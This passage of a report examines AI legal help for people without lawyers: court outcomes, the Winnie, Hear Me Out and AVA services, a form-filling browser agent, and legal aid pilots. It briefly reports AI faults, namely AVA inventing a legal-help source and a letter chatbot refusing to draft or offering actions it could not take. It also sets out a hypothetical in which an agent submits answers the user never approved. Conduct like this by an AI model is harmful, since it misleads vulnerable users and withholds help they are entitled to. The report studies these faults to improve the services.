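### Outcomes

More people are getting into court, but their chances there have changed little. Cohen-Sasson compared freely written complaints that a detection method flagged as AI text with unflagged ones from the same period.

| Cases that have ended | Flagged as AI text | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the court | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant had answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
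| Plaintiff won, where a judge or jury decided for one side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins (3 of 47 compared with 28 of 333) could easily be chance, but the difference in dismissals is less likely to be. The flagged complaints did worse even though they looked more professional because they cited more law, with a median of 6 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4.

Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations for the higher dismissal rate. AI may add legal polish but not the specific facts that federal judges look for. It may also make it easier to file weak cases that people would once have dropped, or lead people to believe that a weak case is strong. If AI only makes weak cases easier to file, the higher dismissal rate doesn't mean that it harmed good ones. If it gives people false hope, they lose money and time.

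Shah and Levy found less change when they compared cases that ended within 180 days before and after ChatGPT's release. Judges dismissed about 60% of self-represented cases before and 63% after, settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. Georgetown Law reads the fall in losses as a possible improvement. But a dismissal is usually also a defeat for the plaintiff, and dismissals and losses together fell only from 79% to 76%, a small gain at best.

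The number of people who got something rose much more. Among cases that ended within 180 days, settlements went from about 390 a quarter to about 900 by spring 2025, while the total went from about 2,000 to about 4,000. If the older kind of case went on settling at the same rate, the additional cases settled at a rate of roughly

(900 − 390) ÷ (4,000 − 2,000) ≈ 26%.

About a quarter of the new plaintiffs got something from their cases, at least as high a share as before, so they were not obviously bringing worse cases. For that quarter, the result supports the view that imperfect help is better than none. The other three quarters mostly paid a $405 fee, or had it waived, and got nothing. The data do not show how much the settlements were worth, or how much time the failed cases took and how much worry they caused.

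Individual cases suggest that AI can both help and harm people who sue without a lawyer. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that Nan Zhong approached about 80 lawyers and organisations before suing four universities for racial discrimination with AI's help. Zhong has partly defeated an attempt to dismiss one of the suits, but manages software engineers at Google, and few people on low incomes have comparable skills. A defence lawyer, James Tyminski, described a woman who filed five or six very long complaints, which he thinks AI helped to write. The court threw out her case, but he believed she would have recovered something with a lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* notes that no database tracks how often people without lawyers win with AI.

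### Fee waivers, the only sign of income

Federal court records do not include plaintiffs' incomes, and Shah and Levy had no information on who the plaintiffs were. The nearest substitute is a fee waiver, which lets people sue without paying the filing fee in advance if they declare under penalty of perjury that they can't afford it. Cohen-Sasson found waivers in 27.3% of the complaints flagged as AI text and 24.4% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the same period, the share of all self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

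Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after. If the waiver rates apply to these totals, cases with a fee waiver rose by 31%, from about 1,760 a quarter to 2,310, even though their share fell. Cases without a waiver rose by 72%, so only about a quarter of the additional cases had one. Poorer plaintiffs gained some access to the courts, but people who could pay the fee gained more, as sceptics of legal AI predicted.

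Fee waivers are a rough measure of low income because they miss people who would struggle to pay but don't qualify, and people who don't know they can ask. A chatbot could easily mention the waiver to anyone who asks how to sue, so the falling share is a little surprising if AI is helping people on low incomes to file.

### Who uses legal AI, by income

Surveys of AI use by income are scarce. In the UK, AdviceUK's poll found more use among higher earners. In the United States, the law firm Kolmogorov Law surveyed 1,000 adults through the polling company Pollfish in January 2026. Its report, *The AI trust gap* (2026), found that nearly 29% of people in households earning under $50,000 would not trust AI with any legal task, compared with 8% in households earning $150,000 or more.

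A law firm has an interest in finding that people distrust AI, and this one did not publish how many people were in each income group. But the difference between the groups is large, and AdviceUK found one in the same direction. The firm suggests that richer people feel better able to check an answer or cope with a mistake. Poorer people may be right to be cautious, since a wrong answer about rent does more damage to someone without savings. Age may also explain part of the difference, because retired people tend to have lower incomes than people in mid-career, and older people use AI less.

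## Legal assistants offered to the public in Uganda, Australia and Alaska

Three organisations have built AI legal assistants for people who usually face legal problems alone. BarefootLaw, a non-profit in Uganda, built one for remote communities. The National Justice Project, an Australian legal service that works on discrimination, built one that helps people make complaints. The Alaska courts built a chatbot about what happens to a person's property after death. Many of their users are probably poor, old or disabled, but none of the organisations appears to have published how many.

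### Winnie in Uganda

Most Ugandan lawyers work in the capital, Kampala, while most people live in the countryside and cannot afford even basic legal services, according to *BarefootLaw*, the DRK Foundation's profile of an organisation it funds. A chatbot on a website would reach few of them. African Digital Democracy Innovators' *A Bridge Across Uganda's Digital Divide* reports that 21.8% of Ugandans were online in October 2026, about half the rate in neighbouring Kenya. Peter Ongom, who works for a non-profit on rural internet access, says people also face expensive devices, unreliable electricity and a lack of digital skills.

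BarefootLaw therefore reaches people through channels they already use. It began as a Facebook page, and the World Economic Forum's *BarefootLaw* lists mobile phones, radio and community outreach among its other channels. People who hear or read its general advice can contact it for free help with their own case. Some years ago it added a free text-message service for phones that cannot go online. According to Dignited's *You can now reach a lawyer by way of a simple SMS*, people register by texting "Join" to 8500, then send "Law" followed by their question. A single text holds 160 characters, so the first question will often have as little detail as the queries people typed into Frank Bold's Czech chatbot.

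For people who cannot text because they have no phone or cannot write, BarefootLaw runs clinics with a video link to its headquarters, which its AI "lawyer", Winnie, manages automatically, according to Rights CoLab, a human rights organisation. BarefootLaw has also turned shipping containers into solar-powered law centres, called "BarefootLaw Boxes", which it moves to rural areas, according to Devex, a news site on international development. A related project in Bala, in northern Uganda, supplies solar power to a legal support centre, local government buildings and community spaces. On a video call for Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *A Bridge or Substitute for Justice* (2026), the founder, Gerald Abila, pointed out Winnie, which appeared as a desk fitted with a digital tablet.

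A clinic's tablet removes several barriers, because visitors need no phone, data, electricity or account of their own. But they have to travel to it, which is hard for someone who is frail or cannot walk far, and a village clinic may not feel private enough for a woman who wants to talk about a violent husband. BarefootLaw handles domestic abuse as well as land disputes between farmers, and its call centre may better suit some people who have trouble travelling or need more privacy.

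Speaking also helps people who cannot read, as long as the person or AI system they are speaking to understands them. Uganda has around 40 languages. A paralegal from the north can switch from English to Acholi in the middle of a call, but AI systems tend to be weaker in languages with little written text to learn from. Nobody appears to have published a test of Winnie in any Ugandan language. Radio programmes and BarefootLaw's role-playing videos on YouTube also reach people who cannot read, but people cannot use them to get an answer about their own family's land.

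The AI's role is harder to establish. According to The Round Table, a journal on Commonwealth affairs, BarefootLaw launched its AI, Winnie, in 2019 after six years of development, to help with the 100 or so queries that arrived each day. ChatGPT came out three years later, so the original Winnie was probably quite unlike today's chatbots. On MIT Solve, a programme for social entrepreneurs, BarefootLaw describes Winnie as a tool to make its own lawyers more productive, but Rights CoLab's account of the clinics suggests that visitors may use it directly. BarefootLaw's head of communications told The Round Table that the aim was an artificial lawyer at least as good as a human one.

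The difference matters because BarefootLaw has had a lawyer check its answers to written questions. Data Science for Social Good's *Reducing response times to citizen legal questions across Africa* describes a project to speed up those replies. Paralegals or assistant lawyers sort each request, note the legal issues and draft an answer, which a head lawyer approves before it goes out. The head lawyer can therefore catch a mistake, such as a wrong deadline, before it reaches a farmer. If Winnie now answers anyone without that check, the farmer has lost the best protection in the system. BarefootLaw's lawyers do not represent people in court, so a client whose dispute goes to court needs another lawyer or has to go alone.

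Rights CoLab reports that BarefootLaw has given over 940,000 users access to legal information and that close to 18,000 of them have had their problems conclusively resolved. The African Visionary Fund, another funder, puts the number at 17,858. That is under 2% of users, but many of the others may only have wanted information. At 100 queries a day, BarefootLaw receives 18,000 in about six months, so most people who ask it something either do not get the problem resolved or never report back.

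The figure of 18,000 is the closest any of the three services has come to publishing an outcome. It counts problems that ended after people got help, but some would have ended anyway, and there is no comparison group to show how many. It also doesn't show how many of these people came through a village clinic and how many through Facebook, which someone with a smartphone in Kampala can use just as easily.

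### Hear Me Out in Australia

Australia has nearly 300 official complaint bodies, and people who go to the wrong one can lose time when deadlines are short. A worker, for example, has only 21 days to bring an unfair dismissal claim. *The Moving Frontier* (Newhouse, Ramesh and de Silva, 2026) describes how the National Justice Project tried to solve this problem over six years. Newhouse is the project's chief executive and the other two are law students there, so the paper is partly an organisation's account of its own work.

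Its first attempt, in 2020, was a set of chatbots that law students at Macquarie University built from fixed questions and branches. Disability discrimination alone required 268 conditional questions, because the answer depends on the state, the industry and what adjustments would be reasonable. The chatbots also could not handle people's accounts of upsetting events, which seldom follow the order of a statute.

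The project then changed approach and opened Call It Out in 2022 with the Jumbunna Institute, an Indigenous research centre in Sydney. Call It Out is a register where First Nations people and witnesses can report racism anonymously in their own words. It received 497 reports in its first year, and researchers at the institute own and analyse them. Hear Me Out, the AI tool, combines this open format with help for the individual.

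A user types an account of what happened. The system finds relevant passages in its material on complaint bodies, combines them with a template for the user's state, and suggests where and how to complain. A writing tool then helps to draft the complaint. People don't need to know whether their problem is a discrimination, consumer or health care matter before they can get help. It seems the user still has to send the complaint and follow up on it.

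The project developed Hear Me Out with a refugee law centre at the University of New South Wales, the law firm K&L Gates and a digital design agency, with support from a New South Wales government fund. First Nations researchers helped to create Call It Out, but Newhouse and colleagues name no disability or older people's organisation among Hear Me Out's partners. In a six-month pilot in New South Wales, the tool helped with more than 400 complaints, a third of them about police, legal, human rights and discrimination issues. The full version launched in March 2025 and covered more than 75 bodies. Hear Me Out expanded to Victoria in November 2025, and a trial version for Western Australia is under way.

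It is free to use, and the organisation has to raise the money for it. The Australian government committed up to 2 million Australian dollars in September 2026, but that money was for Call It Out.

No human takes over if the user gets stuck. Newhouse and colleagues see this as a gap, and cite 2019 research in which people who used self-help material for a legal problem also used a legal adviser 63.8% of the time. They plan to add a clinic or a referral service and have tried this with Monash University. They acknowledge that people's unguided accounts can be incomplete, and want the tool to ask for more details before it chooses a complaint body. *LexPilot*'s experiments with missing facts suggest that this would help, though only if the tool asks the right questions.

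Newhouse and colleagues report that 20,874 people made 24,895 visits to the website between March and September 2026. They also report a "regular visitor rate" of 26%, which they take to mean that about one visitor in four returns each week, and so that people use the tool repeatedly to work on complaints. The totals do not allow this. If 26% of visitors had come back even once, there would have been at least

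20,874 × 1.26 ≈ 26,300

visits, some 1,400 more than there were. At most 19% of visitors can have returned at all in the whole period, unless the website counts the same person as new on each device. Most people came once, which would be fine if they left with what they needed.

Monthly "conversions" rose from 227 to 1,351. In website statistics, a conversion is a visitor doing what the site's owner wants, but Newhouse and colleagues do not say which action they counted. If it was starting a complaint, people started three times as many complaints in a single month of 2026 as in the whole pilot. If it was clicking through to a factsheet, the rise is much less impressive.

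These figures measure only use. Newhouse and colleagues publish nothing on how often the tool picks the right body, how often complaints succeed, or who the users are. This is partly a sensible precaution. Users are told not to enter personal details, and the tool keeps nothing that could identify them, which matters to anyone complaining about the police. An optional, anonymous question about age, disability and income would show who uses the tool without identifying them. Roughly one Australian in five has a disability, so a much lower share among users would suggest that the tool may not be reaching disabled people.

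The same gap affects the project's other aim, pooling complaints as evidence of wider mistreatment. Newhouse and colleagues argue that official complaint figures miss people who never complain, but Hear Me Out's figures will leave out anyone who never goes online. A pattern of bad treatment in, say, care homes could be missing from both. Their examples of data influencing parliament come from Call It Out, so Hear Me Out's value as evidence is still unproven.

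### AVA in Alaska

The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. It is for people without a lawyer, many of whom are presumably widows, widowers and adult children. The Alaska Court System's user guide, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, describes the assistant as free and available at any hour to anybody with internet access. Users read and agree to some conditions before typing their questions.

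AVA draws only on the courts' self-help pages, and each answer links to the pages it relied on. It can explain procedures and identify forms, but it cannot advise people on what to do, look at a will or a completed form, file anything, or answer questions about other kinds of case, such as eviction.

Stacey Marz, administrative director of Alaska's courts, told NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) that the team had originally hoped the chatbot could do what staff of the courts' self-help service do for callers. The team gave this up because the answers were sometimes wrong or incomplete. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) paid for the start of the work, and Tom Martin's company LawDroid built the chatbot. The team had planned to finish in three months, but the project took well over a year.

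The team spent most of that time on accuracy. They had told AVA to use only the court's material, but early versions strayed from it regardless of the underlying model. When asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, which does not exist. Restricting a chatbot to official sources reduces made-up answers but does not eliminate them, so a supplier's promise that it "only uses official sources" does not guarantee accuracy.

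Testers also objected to AVA's tone. Early versions offered condolences, but the team removed them after testers said they were tired of hearing that everybody was sorry for their loss. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) reports that the team also compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic on both tone and accuracy. Checking only accuracy would have missed the problem with the condolences, which could easily have made a grieving person close the window.

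To test AVA, the team wrote 91 questions, such as which form transfers the title of a dead relative's car. A person had to mark every reply, which took too long, so the team cut the list to 16 questions, or 15 according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. The short list mixes common questions, complicated ones and some that AVA had got wrong.

A short test can miss a lot. Suppose that a chatbot gets one question in ten wrong, and that the test questions are a random sample. Its chance of a perfect score is

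0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19%

on 16 questions, and well under one in ten thousand on 91. AVA's 16 questions are harder than a random sample, which makes the test stricter than this suggests. But the developers have also spent months correcting AVA on those very questions, so it may do better on them than on whatever a member of the public types next. Marz set a target of complete accuracy, and no test of this length could show that AVA has reached it.

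The court would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier replaces the underlying model, and this is where the cost lies. Under one set-up, 20 questions to AVA cost about 11 cents. Runyon advises courts to set aside 30% of one person's time for the content and checking, and 30% of another's for the technical work. If a full-time post costs $100,000 a year, that is $60,000, enough to pay for

60,000 ÷ 0.0055 ≈ 11 million

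questions, or about 15 for every Alaskan. A chatbot for one subject in a small state therefore costs nearly as much to run for 500 users as for 50,000.

The courts released AVA in January 2026, according to Court Leader's Advantage. Shortly before, NBC News had described the project as a year of false starts and false answers. The State Justice Institute, which supports the state courts, presents the delay as evidence that NCSC was careful. Both descriptions seem fair, and the caution probably kept some families from getting the wrong form.

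There appear to be no public figures on AVA's use since its release or on its accuracy. The courts keep transcripts and may let an outside organisation audit the answers and publish a report. That would be more informative than the 99% accuracy in legal conversations that Runyon reports for Beagle+, a similar chatbot in British Columbia, because Beagle+'s makers did the testing themselves.

One of AVA's instructions could shut out the people who most need it. Users must not enter "personal, private, or financial information", and the examples given are names, addresses, bank details and Social Security numbers. A cautious user might therefore leave out the value of the estate, which partly determines whether a family can avoid a full probate case.

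AVA's guide also urges users to check each answer against the linked court pages. Good links make this much easier than searching, and a confident reader can do it in a few minutes. But people who turned to AVA because the court's pages were too hard to read, or too slow to get through with a screen reader, have to return to those pages to check its answers.

### Who does the checking

The three services divide the work between the organisation and the user very differently, as their position on the six steps shows.

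| Step | Winnie | Hear Me Out | AVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the tool | Clinics, phone, text, radio, internet | Internet | Internet |
| Operate it | Can talk by phone or video | Types on a website | Types on a website |
| Describe the problem | Staff can ask questions | Own words, with few prompts so far | Own words, without personal or financial details |
| Receive a correct answer | Lawyer approves written replies | Draws on material about complaint bodies | Draws on court pages |
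| Judge the answer | Lawyer has already done so | User | User, with links to the source |
| Act on it | Help with disputes, but not in court | Help with drafting | Names the form |

BarefootLaw does the most for people who are offline or cannot read, mainly through staff, phones and buildings. The AI could help by sorting questions and drafting replies. Letting it reply alone would be the cheapest way to use it, but then the person seeking help, rather than a lawyer, would have to check the answers and would be poorly placed to do so.

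Hear Me Out and AVA leave more to the user, so they can serve any number of people at little extra cost. Hear Me Out is strongest at the third step, because people can describe what happened without knowing the legal name for it. AVA is strongest at the fourth and fifth steps, because it covers one subject in one state and shows its sources. Neither does much for people without internet, who have an offline route only where another service provides one. Blind people and people who can't use a mouse would need an accessible interface, and neither organisation seems to have published tests with them.

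A court or charity could combine these strengths by putting an assistant like AVA on a tablet in a library, beside a phone that connects to the court's self-help staff. It could then count how many people picked up the phone, and after which answers.

### An agent that fills in the form

All three services leave all or most of the last step to the user, who has to find the right page, complete the form and send it. In *LegalWebAgent*, Tan and Benyekhlef (2025), at the University of Montreal, describe a prototype they built to do this for people. It connects a language model to a web browser, so that the model can click, type and scroll like a person.

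The system has three parts. The first part works out what the user wants and makes a plan. If someone asks for the rental dispute office nearest to a postcode, the plan is to search for the service and then narrow the search to Montreal. The second part reads the page's code and a screenshot with every link, button and box numbered, then picks an action, such as clicking number 12. The third part carries out the action and returns the changed page. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes or reaches its step limit.

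The screenshot is included because code alone can be misleading, for example when a menu appears only when the mouse hovers over part of the page. Blind people also complain about such menus. An agent that can see the page might help a blind tenant use a badly made court website that she cannot use herself.

Tan and Benyekhlef tested three models on 15 tasks about civil law in Québec. Four tasks were questions about rights, such as whether a landlord can raise the rent without notice. Eight involved finding something, such as free legal help in Montreal. The other three involved taking action, with one form to fill in and two appointments to book. They reported success rates of 86.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 86.7% for DeepSeek's model and 80% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for an average of 84.4%.

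The detailed results do not quite match. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each failed both difficult searches of a case-law database and one of the two bookings, so neither can have completed more than 12 of the 15 tasks (80%). The discrepancy is only one task. These models are long out of date, and agents of late 2026 would very likely do better.

The tests are weaker evidence about acting on a legal problem than the overall rates suggest. All three models completed the only form tested, but it was on an imitation website that the researchers built to avoid wasting a court's time, and the researchers supplied the personal details. Real court websites may require a login, an identity check, a fee or a scanned lease, and a tenant may not know which box her problem belongs in. The average time per task ranged from a minute and a half for GPT-4o to 12 minutes for DeepSeek.

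In the design that Tan and Benyekhlef describe, the agent fills in the fields, uploads files, submits the form and shows a confirmation number. The user has asked for the form, unlike in Keating and Gosling's story, where the assistant wrote to a landlord unprompted and most respondents disliked it. But a user who agrees to send a form has not necessarily agreed to what it says. An answer to an eviction claim may ask whether the tenant owes the rent. If Marian told the agent that she was "a bit behind", it might tick "yes" and leave blank the box about the broken heating, which could have been her defence. In many courts the person who files also declares that the contents are true.

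The obvious safeguard is for the agent to stop before sending the form, read back each answer in plain words, mark the ones it inferred, and wait for approval. This works for people who can follow the summary, but a person with dementia, or someone who was never sure what the form was for, may approve whatever the agent presents. A relative who does the typing, like the son in M.E.L Research's study, at least knows the person and can answer questions about the form afterwards.

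## AI in the hands of legal aid staff

Legal aid workers can also use AI on a client's behalf. The client phones or visits and talks to a worker, who uses AI to find a rule, summarise papers or draft a letter, and checks the result before the client relies on it. Citizens Advice has built an assistant called Caddy for its advisers to use in this way. According to Stanford Legal Design Lab, Caddy's rules are that clients always speak to a human, a supervisor reviews every AI response, and the assistant uses only a set of trusted sources.

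When staff use the AI, the client doesn't have to operate the tool or judge the answer, which are two of the six steps. The worker can also help the client describe the problem, for example by asking for the date on the notice if the client doesn't mention it. The client needs no account or data, but has to get through to an office, which can be harder than opening a chatbot. At the last step, some offices send the letter themselves and others leave that to the client.

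### Letters for disabled tenants in San Bernardino

American landlords must make reasonable exceptions to their rules for disabled tenants, such as letting a service dog live in a building that bans pets. Disputes over these exceptions made up 44.2% of fair housing complaints in 2022, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Federal Housing Protections for People with Disabilities*. Tenants have to ask for an exception first. *California Housing Rights for People with Disabilities*, a page on the lawyer's commercial site Terms.Law, advises asking in writing and explaining the need, and notes that tenants don't have to disclose their diagnosis.

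A letter requesting an exception must identify the tenant and the home, ask for a particular change, and explain why a disability makes the change necessary. It then cites the law, which in California means the federal Fair Housing Act and the state's equivalent. Marian, the invented tenant with low vision, could use such a letter to ask her landlord to phone her about notices as well as taping them to her door.

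The Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, which serves low-income residents of a Californian county, gets more than 100 calls a day from tenants. It helps 9,000 to 10,000 clients a year through its hotline, and an estimated 15,000 more calls never get through. Tenants who do get through tell their story to an intake worker and again, often days later, to a lawyer. The lawyer may write the letter or may give the tenant a template to fill in alone. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Demand Letter AI* (2025) describes how five students spent two terms designing a faster process with the society:

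1. An intake worker checks that the caller qualifies for help.
2. A chatbot called Sofia interviews the client for 10 to 15 minutes about the disability, the change they want, the landlord and any earlier requests.
3. The model drafts a letter within seconds, in the society's format and with the relevant laws.
4. A lawyer reads the draft alongside a summary or transcript of the interview, corrects it and approves it.
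5. The client sends it to the landlord.

The students wrote detailed instructions for an existing model rather than training their own. They gave it government guidance, the text of the laws and old letters with the private details removed, and told it not to give legal advice.

In this design, the client still has to use a chatbot to describe the problem. The students tested it with a few people, including law students playing clients. They planned to add support for screen readers, Spanish and speech later, so they had not yet shown that disabled tenants, the tool's intended users, could use it.

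### What the lawyers found, and what failed

The students required a draft to contain no made-up facts or laws, state the law correctly, have the structure and tone of a lawyer's letter, and leave out nothing important. The society's lawyers scored drafts on accuracy, tone and completeness, and thought them 80% to 90% ready to send. They typically wanted to add an offer of a doctor's note or change the landlord's deadline. The lab did not publish the scores or the number of letters, and its examples mostly concern dogs. The students had not yet tested requests such as an exemption from a parking fee.

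None of the four standards addresses whether a letter tells the landlord too much. The sample letter discloses the tenant's anxiety disorder, although tenants do not have to name a diagnosis. A lawyer who checks only whether the letter is accurate and complete could easily approve it.

Early versions had more obvious faults. The chatbot sometimes refused to write the letter, ended the interview without producing one, or offered to email the landlord, which it could not do. It also got stuck repeating a question the user had already answered. The students reduced these faults but did not eliminate them.

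A new class continued the work in 2026 and found a more dangerous fault. Hagan and Al Haider (2026) explain in *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* that a long interview could exceed the amount of text the model can handle at once. A request the tenant made early on, such as for permission to keep an emotional support animal, could then be missing from a letter that still read well. The students' solution was to store each key fact as the client gives it and write the letter from that record. A lawyer who reads only the letter would not notice the omission, but the client would, so staff could also read the letter to the client over the phone before sending it.

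Two sensible design choices caused other faults. A safeguard that ended conversations under certain conditions sometimes did so before the chatbot had collected all the facts. Another version let tenants choose how long the landlord had to respond, and in testing, distressed users demanded changes within 24 hours. The legal aid partner pointed out that the response period was a legal matter, so the students set a standard one.

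The likely time saving has also shrunk. In 2025 the students assumed that a lawyer takes two to three hours to write a letter, and estimated that AI would save 1.5 to 2.5 hours of staff time per client. Hagan and Al Haider say drafting takes 30 to 60 minutes at their unnamed 2026 partner. If reviewing an AI draft takes 10 to 20 minutes, as the first class expected, the saving on drafting is 10 to 50 minutes. The chatbot's interview might save more time, but only if the lawyer does not have to repeat it.

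By summer 2026, none of the five tools from that year's class was ready for wide release. The students working on accommodation letters had not calculated what their tool would cost to run.

### How much a lawyer's check is worth

Another team in the 2026 class built a tool that looks for legal defects in eviction notices. It concluded that a tool that is right 70% of the time is safer with a lawyer's sign-off than one that is right 95% of the time without it. That depends on how many mistakes the lawyer catches. If she catches a share *r* of them, the first arrangement leaves fewer errors only when

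0.30 × (1 − *r*) < 0.05,

so *r* must be above about 83%. A tired volunteer in a courthouse corridor may not manage that. When the students asked two experienced reviewers to label the same notices, the reviewers disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the model.

The students therefore made the tool give its reasoning, the statute and an exact quotation from the notice for every verdict, so that a lawyer can check a case in a few minutes. Experiments outside legal aid support this approach. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) cites a study by Nielsen and others in which 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In the 2026 paper's own randomised trial, people who had an AI assistant with highlights and citations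 were faster and more accurate at reviewing debt cases that defendants had lost by default.

A third team designed a tool for tenants to use themselves. These tenants had lost an eviction case by default, sometimes without knowing about the case, and were days from being locked out. In tests, stressed users trusted polished text too readily, and the students decided they could not expect a tenant in that position to spot a made-up citation in a sworn statement. They turned the tool into one for trained staff. Hagan and Al Haider conclude that being "better than nothing" is a poor reason to release a tool, though it is a fair way to measure the tool's impact.

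That directly challenges the argument that free AI with faults beats no help at all. The challenge is persuasive for a tool that a legal aid office would offer under its own name. But legal aid offices have too few staff to help everyone in this position, and a tenant who cannot reach a staff member can still open a general-purpose chatbot, which will draft the same sworn statement with nobody checking it.

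### A trial in legal aid offices

In *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2025), Colleen Chien, a law professor at Berkeley, and Miriam Kim, a partner in a law firm, describe a survey of 202 legal aid professionals and a trial they ran with 91 legal aid workers. Participants in the trial got up to two months' access to paid AI tools, including GPT-4, the legal assistant CoCounsel and Gavel, which automates documents. Chien and Kim randomly chose some participants to also receive "concierge" support, which meant examples from colleagues, office hours and individual help.

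By the end of the study, 90% of participants reported being more productive and 75% intended to keep using the tools. Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap* reports that only a quarter described the increase as medium to high, so for most people it was probably small. Among participants who received extra support, 88% reported positive effects, compared with 62% of the others. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that 26-point gap is roughly 17 points either way, so the extra support probably helped, but it is uncertain how much.

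Both groups had the AI tools, so the random assignment can show only the effect of the support. The productivity figures are also the participants' own impressions. Chien and Kim found that participants kept to less risky tasks, such as summaries, first drafts, preliminary research and putting legal language into plain English. That caution limits the harm from errors, and probably also the time saved.

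Before the trial, women were a third as likely as men to use AI tools, but by the end there was no measurable difference. Chien notes in Legal Talk Network's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid* (2024) that about 75% of legal aid professionals are women. If offices leave AI use to staff who are keen on it, the help clients get may depend on which worker answers their call.

### Why some lawyers hold back

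LawSites' *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) reports a survey in which 74% of legal aid organisations were using AI, compared with 37% of the wider profession. The comparison is shaky because the 74% covers any AI, while the 37% covers only generative AI. One of the survey's sponsors, Everlaw, sells legal software.

Lawyers for people facing criminal charges seem more hesitant. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people with experience of public defence, the American system of free lawyers for defendants who cannot pay. All had tried AI, but 59% had not used it for work. They named four main obstacles:

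- Cost: one lawyer who takes public cases privately could not afford even a standard legal database, and another said that the county had to approve every purchase.
- Office rules: some offices allow only AI from the main legal publishers, and others have no rules beyond a general warning.
- Confidentiality: participants would not put details that identify a client into a tool their office had not cleared. Prosecutors also share some evidence only on condition that it never goes into an AI system.
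- Poor results: nine of the 17 found the output unhelpful or unreliable, often because a real case did not support the point the AI cited it for.

Six of the 17 participants were law professors, and the main use participants wanted was searching the hours of police video involved in criminal defence, which a housing lawyer never sees. The obstacles of cost and confidentiality probably apply to civil legal aid more readily than that use does. Cost need not be prohibitive. Thomson Reuters reports that Lone Star Legal Aid in Texas built a research tool for its staff for about $2,000 a year in infrastructure, plus about 300 hours of staff time. The organisation is still preparing its chatbot for the public, which is harder to build.

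Participants in Cheong and colleagues' study saw some use for AI in writing to clients, for example to simplify a letter to the reading level of an 11-year-old. Nearly all thought that talking to clients had to remain a human job. One reason was that people rarely confide painful facts to a computer, and those facts can shorten a client's sentence.

Staff also have to deal with the AI their clients use at home. One participant described having to talk clients out of answers they got from ChatGPT. Citizens Advice's consultation response, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, reports that the charity's advisers have trouble with clients who do not believe their advice. Staff may therefore spend some of the time they save by using AI on correcting the AI answers their clients bring to them.

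### Whether more people get help

The time AI saves legal aid staff does not automatically let them see more clients. Bréyon Austin took part in Chien and Kim's trial at a free drop-in clinic in San Francisco, where volunteers have about an hour with each person. Looking up a local rule used to take 20 minutes or more, but took almost no time with AI. Staff, who ask for each client's consent before using AI, used the time they saved to listen. Austin said people left feeling "heard, respected and connected". This is a benefit, especially for someone who struggles to explain a problem, but an hour-long appointment still serves one person.

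Even if an office used every saved minute for new clients, the gain would be limited because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that research and drafting take 30% of the staff time on a case and AI cuts that part by 60%. The office could then take on

1 ÷ (1 − 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 1.22

times as many clients. One that now helps 50 of every 100 people who ask would help about 61. The people it still turned away would gain nothing from its AI, and neither would those who never asked.

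In San Bernardino, the queue starts at the phone line, so faster drafting helps only if the office moves staff from letters to calls. Another team in the 2026 class tried to shorten a housing hotline's queue with an AI system that interviews callers in English or Spanish. An early version could tell callers at the end that they did not qualify. The students removed this feature because a mistake would turn away an eligible client before any person had looked at the case, and the system now passes doubtful cases to staff. When the partner's paralegals tried it, they found a breakdown in the Spanish version that earlier tests had missed. An AI receptionist also loses one advantage of having staff use AI, because the caller is back to explaining the problem to a machine.

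The strongest claims about extra clients come from a company that sells legal AI. Thomson Reuters' *AI for Justice Program Year 1 Impact Report* reports an average saving of about 250 hours per lawyer a year and claims that lawyers serve up to twice as many clients a day. In a working year of 1,800 hours, saving 250 hours would allow at most 16% more clients. Serving twice as many would require saving 900 hours, but the report's heaviest users saved 400 to 750. Lawyers may serve twice as many clients on some days or in some kinds of work, but that cannot be typical.

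Pilots have produced better evidence about the quality of AI drafts than about the effects on clients. Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, tested AI that writes up the advice a client has just received. *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that advisers generated over 500 letters. More than 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed no more than two or three minutes of editing. The letters also help clients by giving them a plain record of what to do next, whether or not the charity takes on new clients.

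Nobody appears to have published a count of a legal aid office's clients before and after it adopted AI, compared with a similar office. The San Bernardino students proposed a before-and-after count, but their tool has not reached a pilot. Chien and Kim expect that giving lawyers AI would increase coverage only modestly. They think tools that legal aid lawyers design for the public could reach far more people, though those people would have to use the tools and judge the answers themselves.

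## Rules and proposals for legal AI used by the public

A legal aid lawyer who sends a letter drafted by AI is responsible for what it says, but if a tenant gets the same letter straight from a chatbot, there may be nobody to hold responsible. The Legal Services Board commissioned the consultancy o-x.ai to review the rules that might protect people in the tenant's position, and published the results in June 2026. In the United States, lawyers, judges and legislators have proposed rules, some to encourage legal AI for the public and others to restrict it.

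### Rules that assume a lawyer

o-x.ai collected 234 documents by 70 organisations in eight jurisdictions, half of them British, ranging from laws and technical standards to the usage policies of AI companies. An AI tool called Kompass helped to find the documents and to record how fully each one covered 17 themes, such as accuracy, accessibility and complaints, and people checked its work. The researchers also interviewed nine people from technology companies, regulators, consumer groups and industry bodies. They stopped collecting documents on 6 March 2026.

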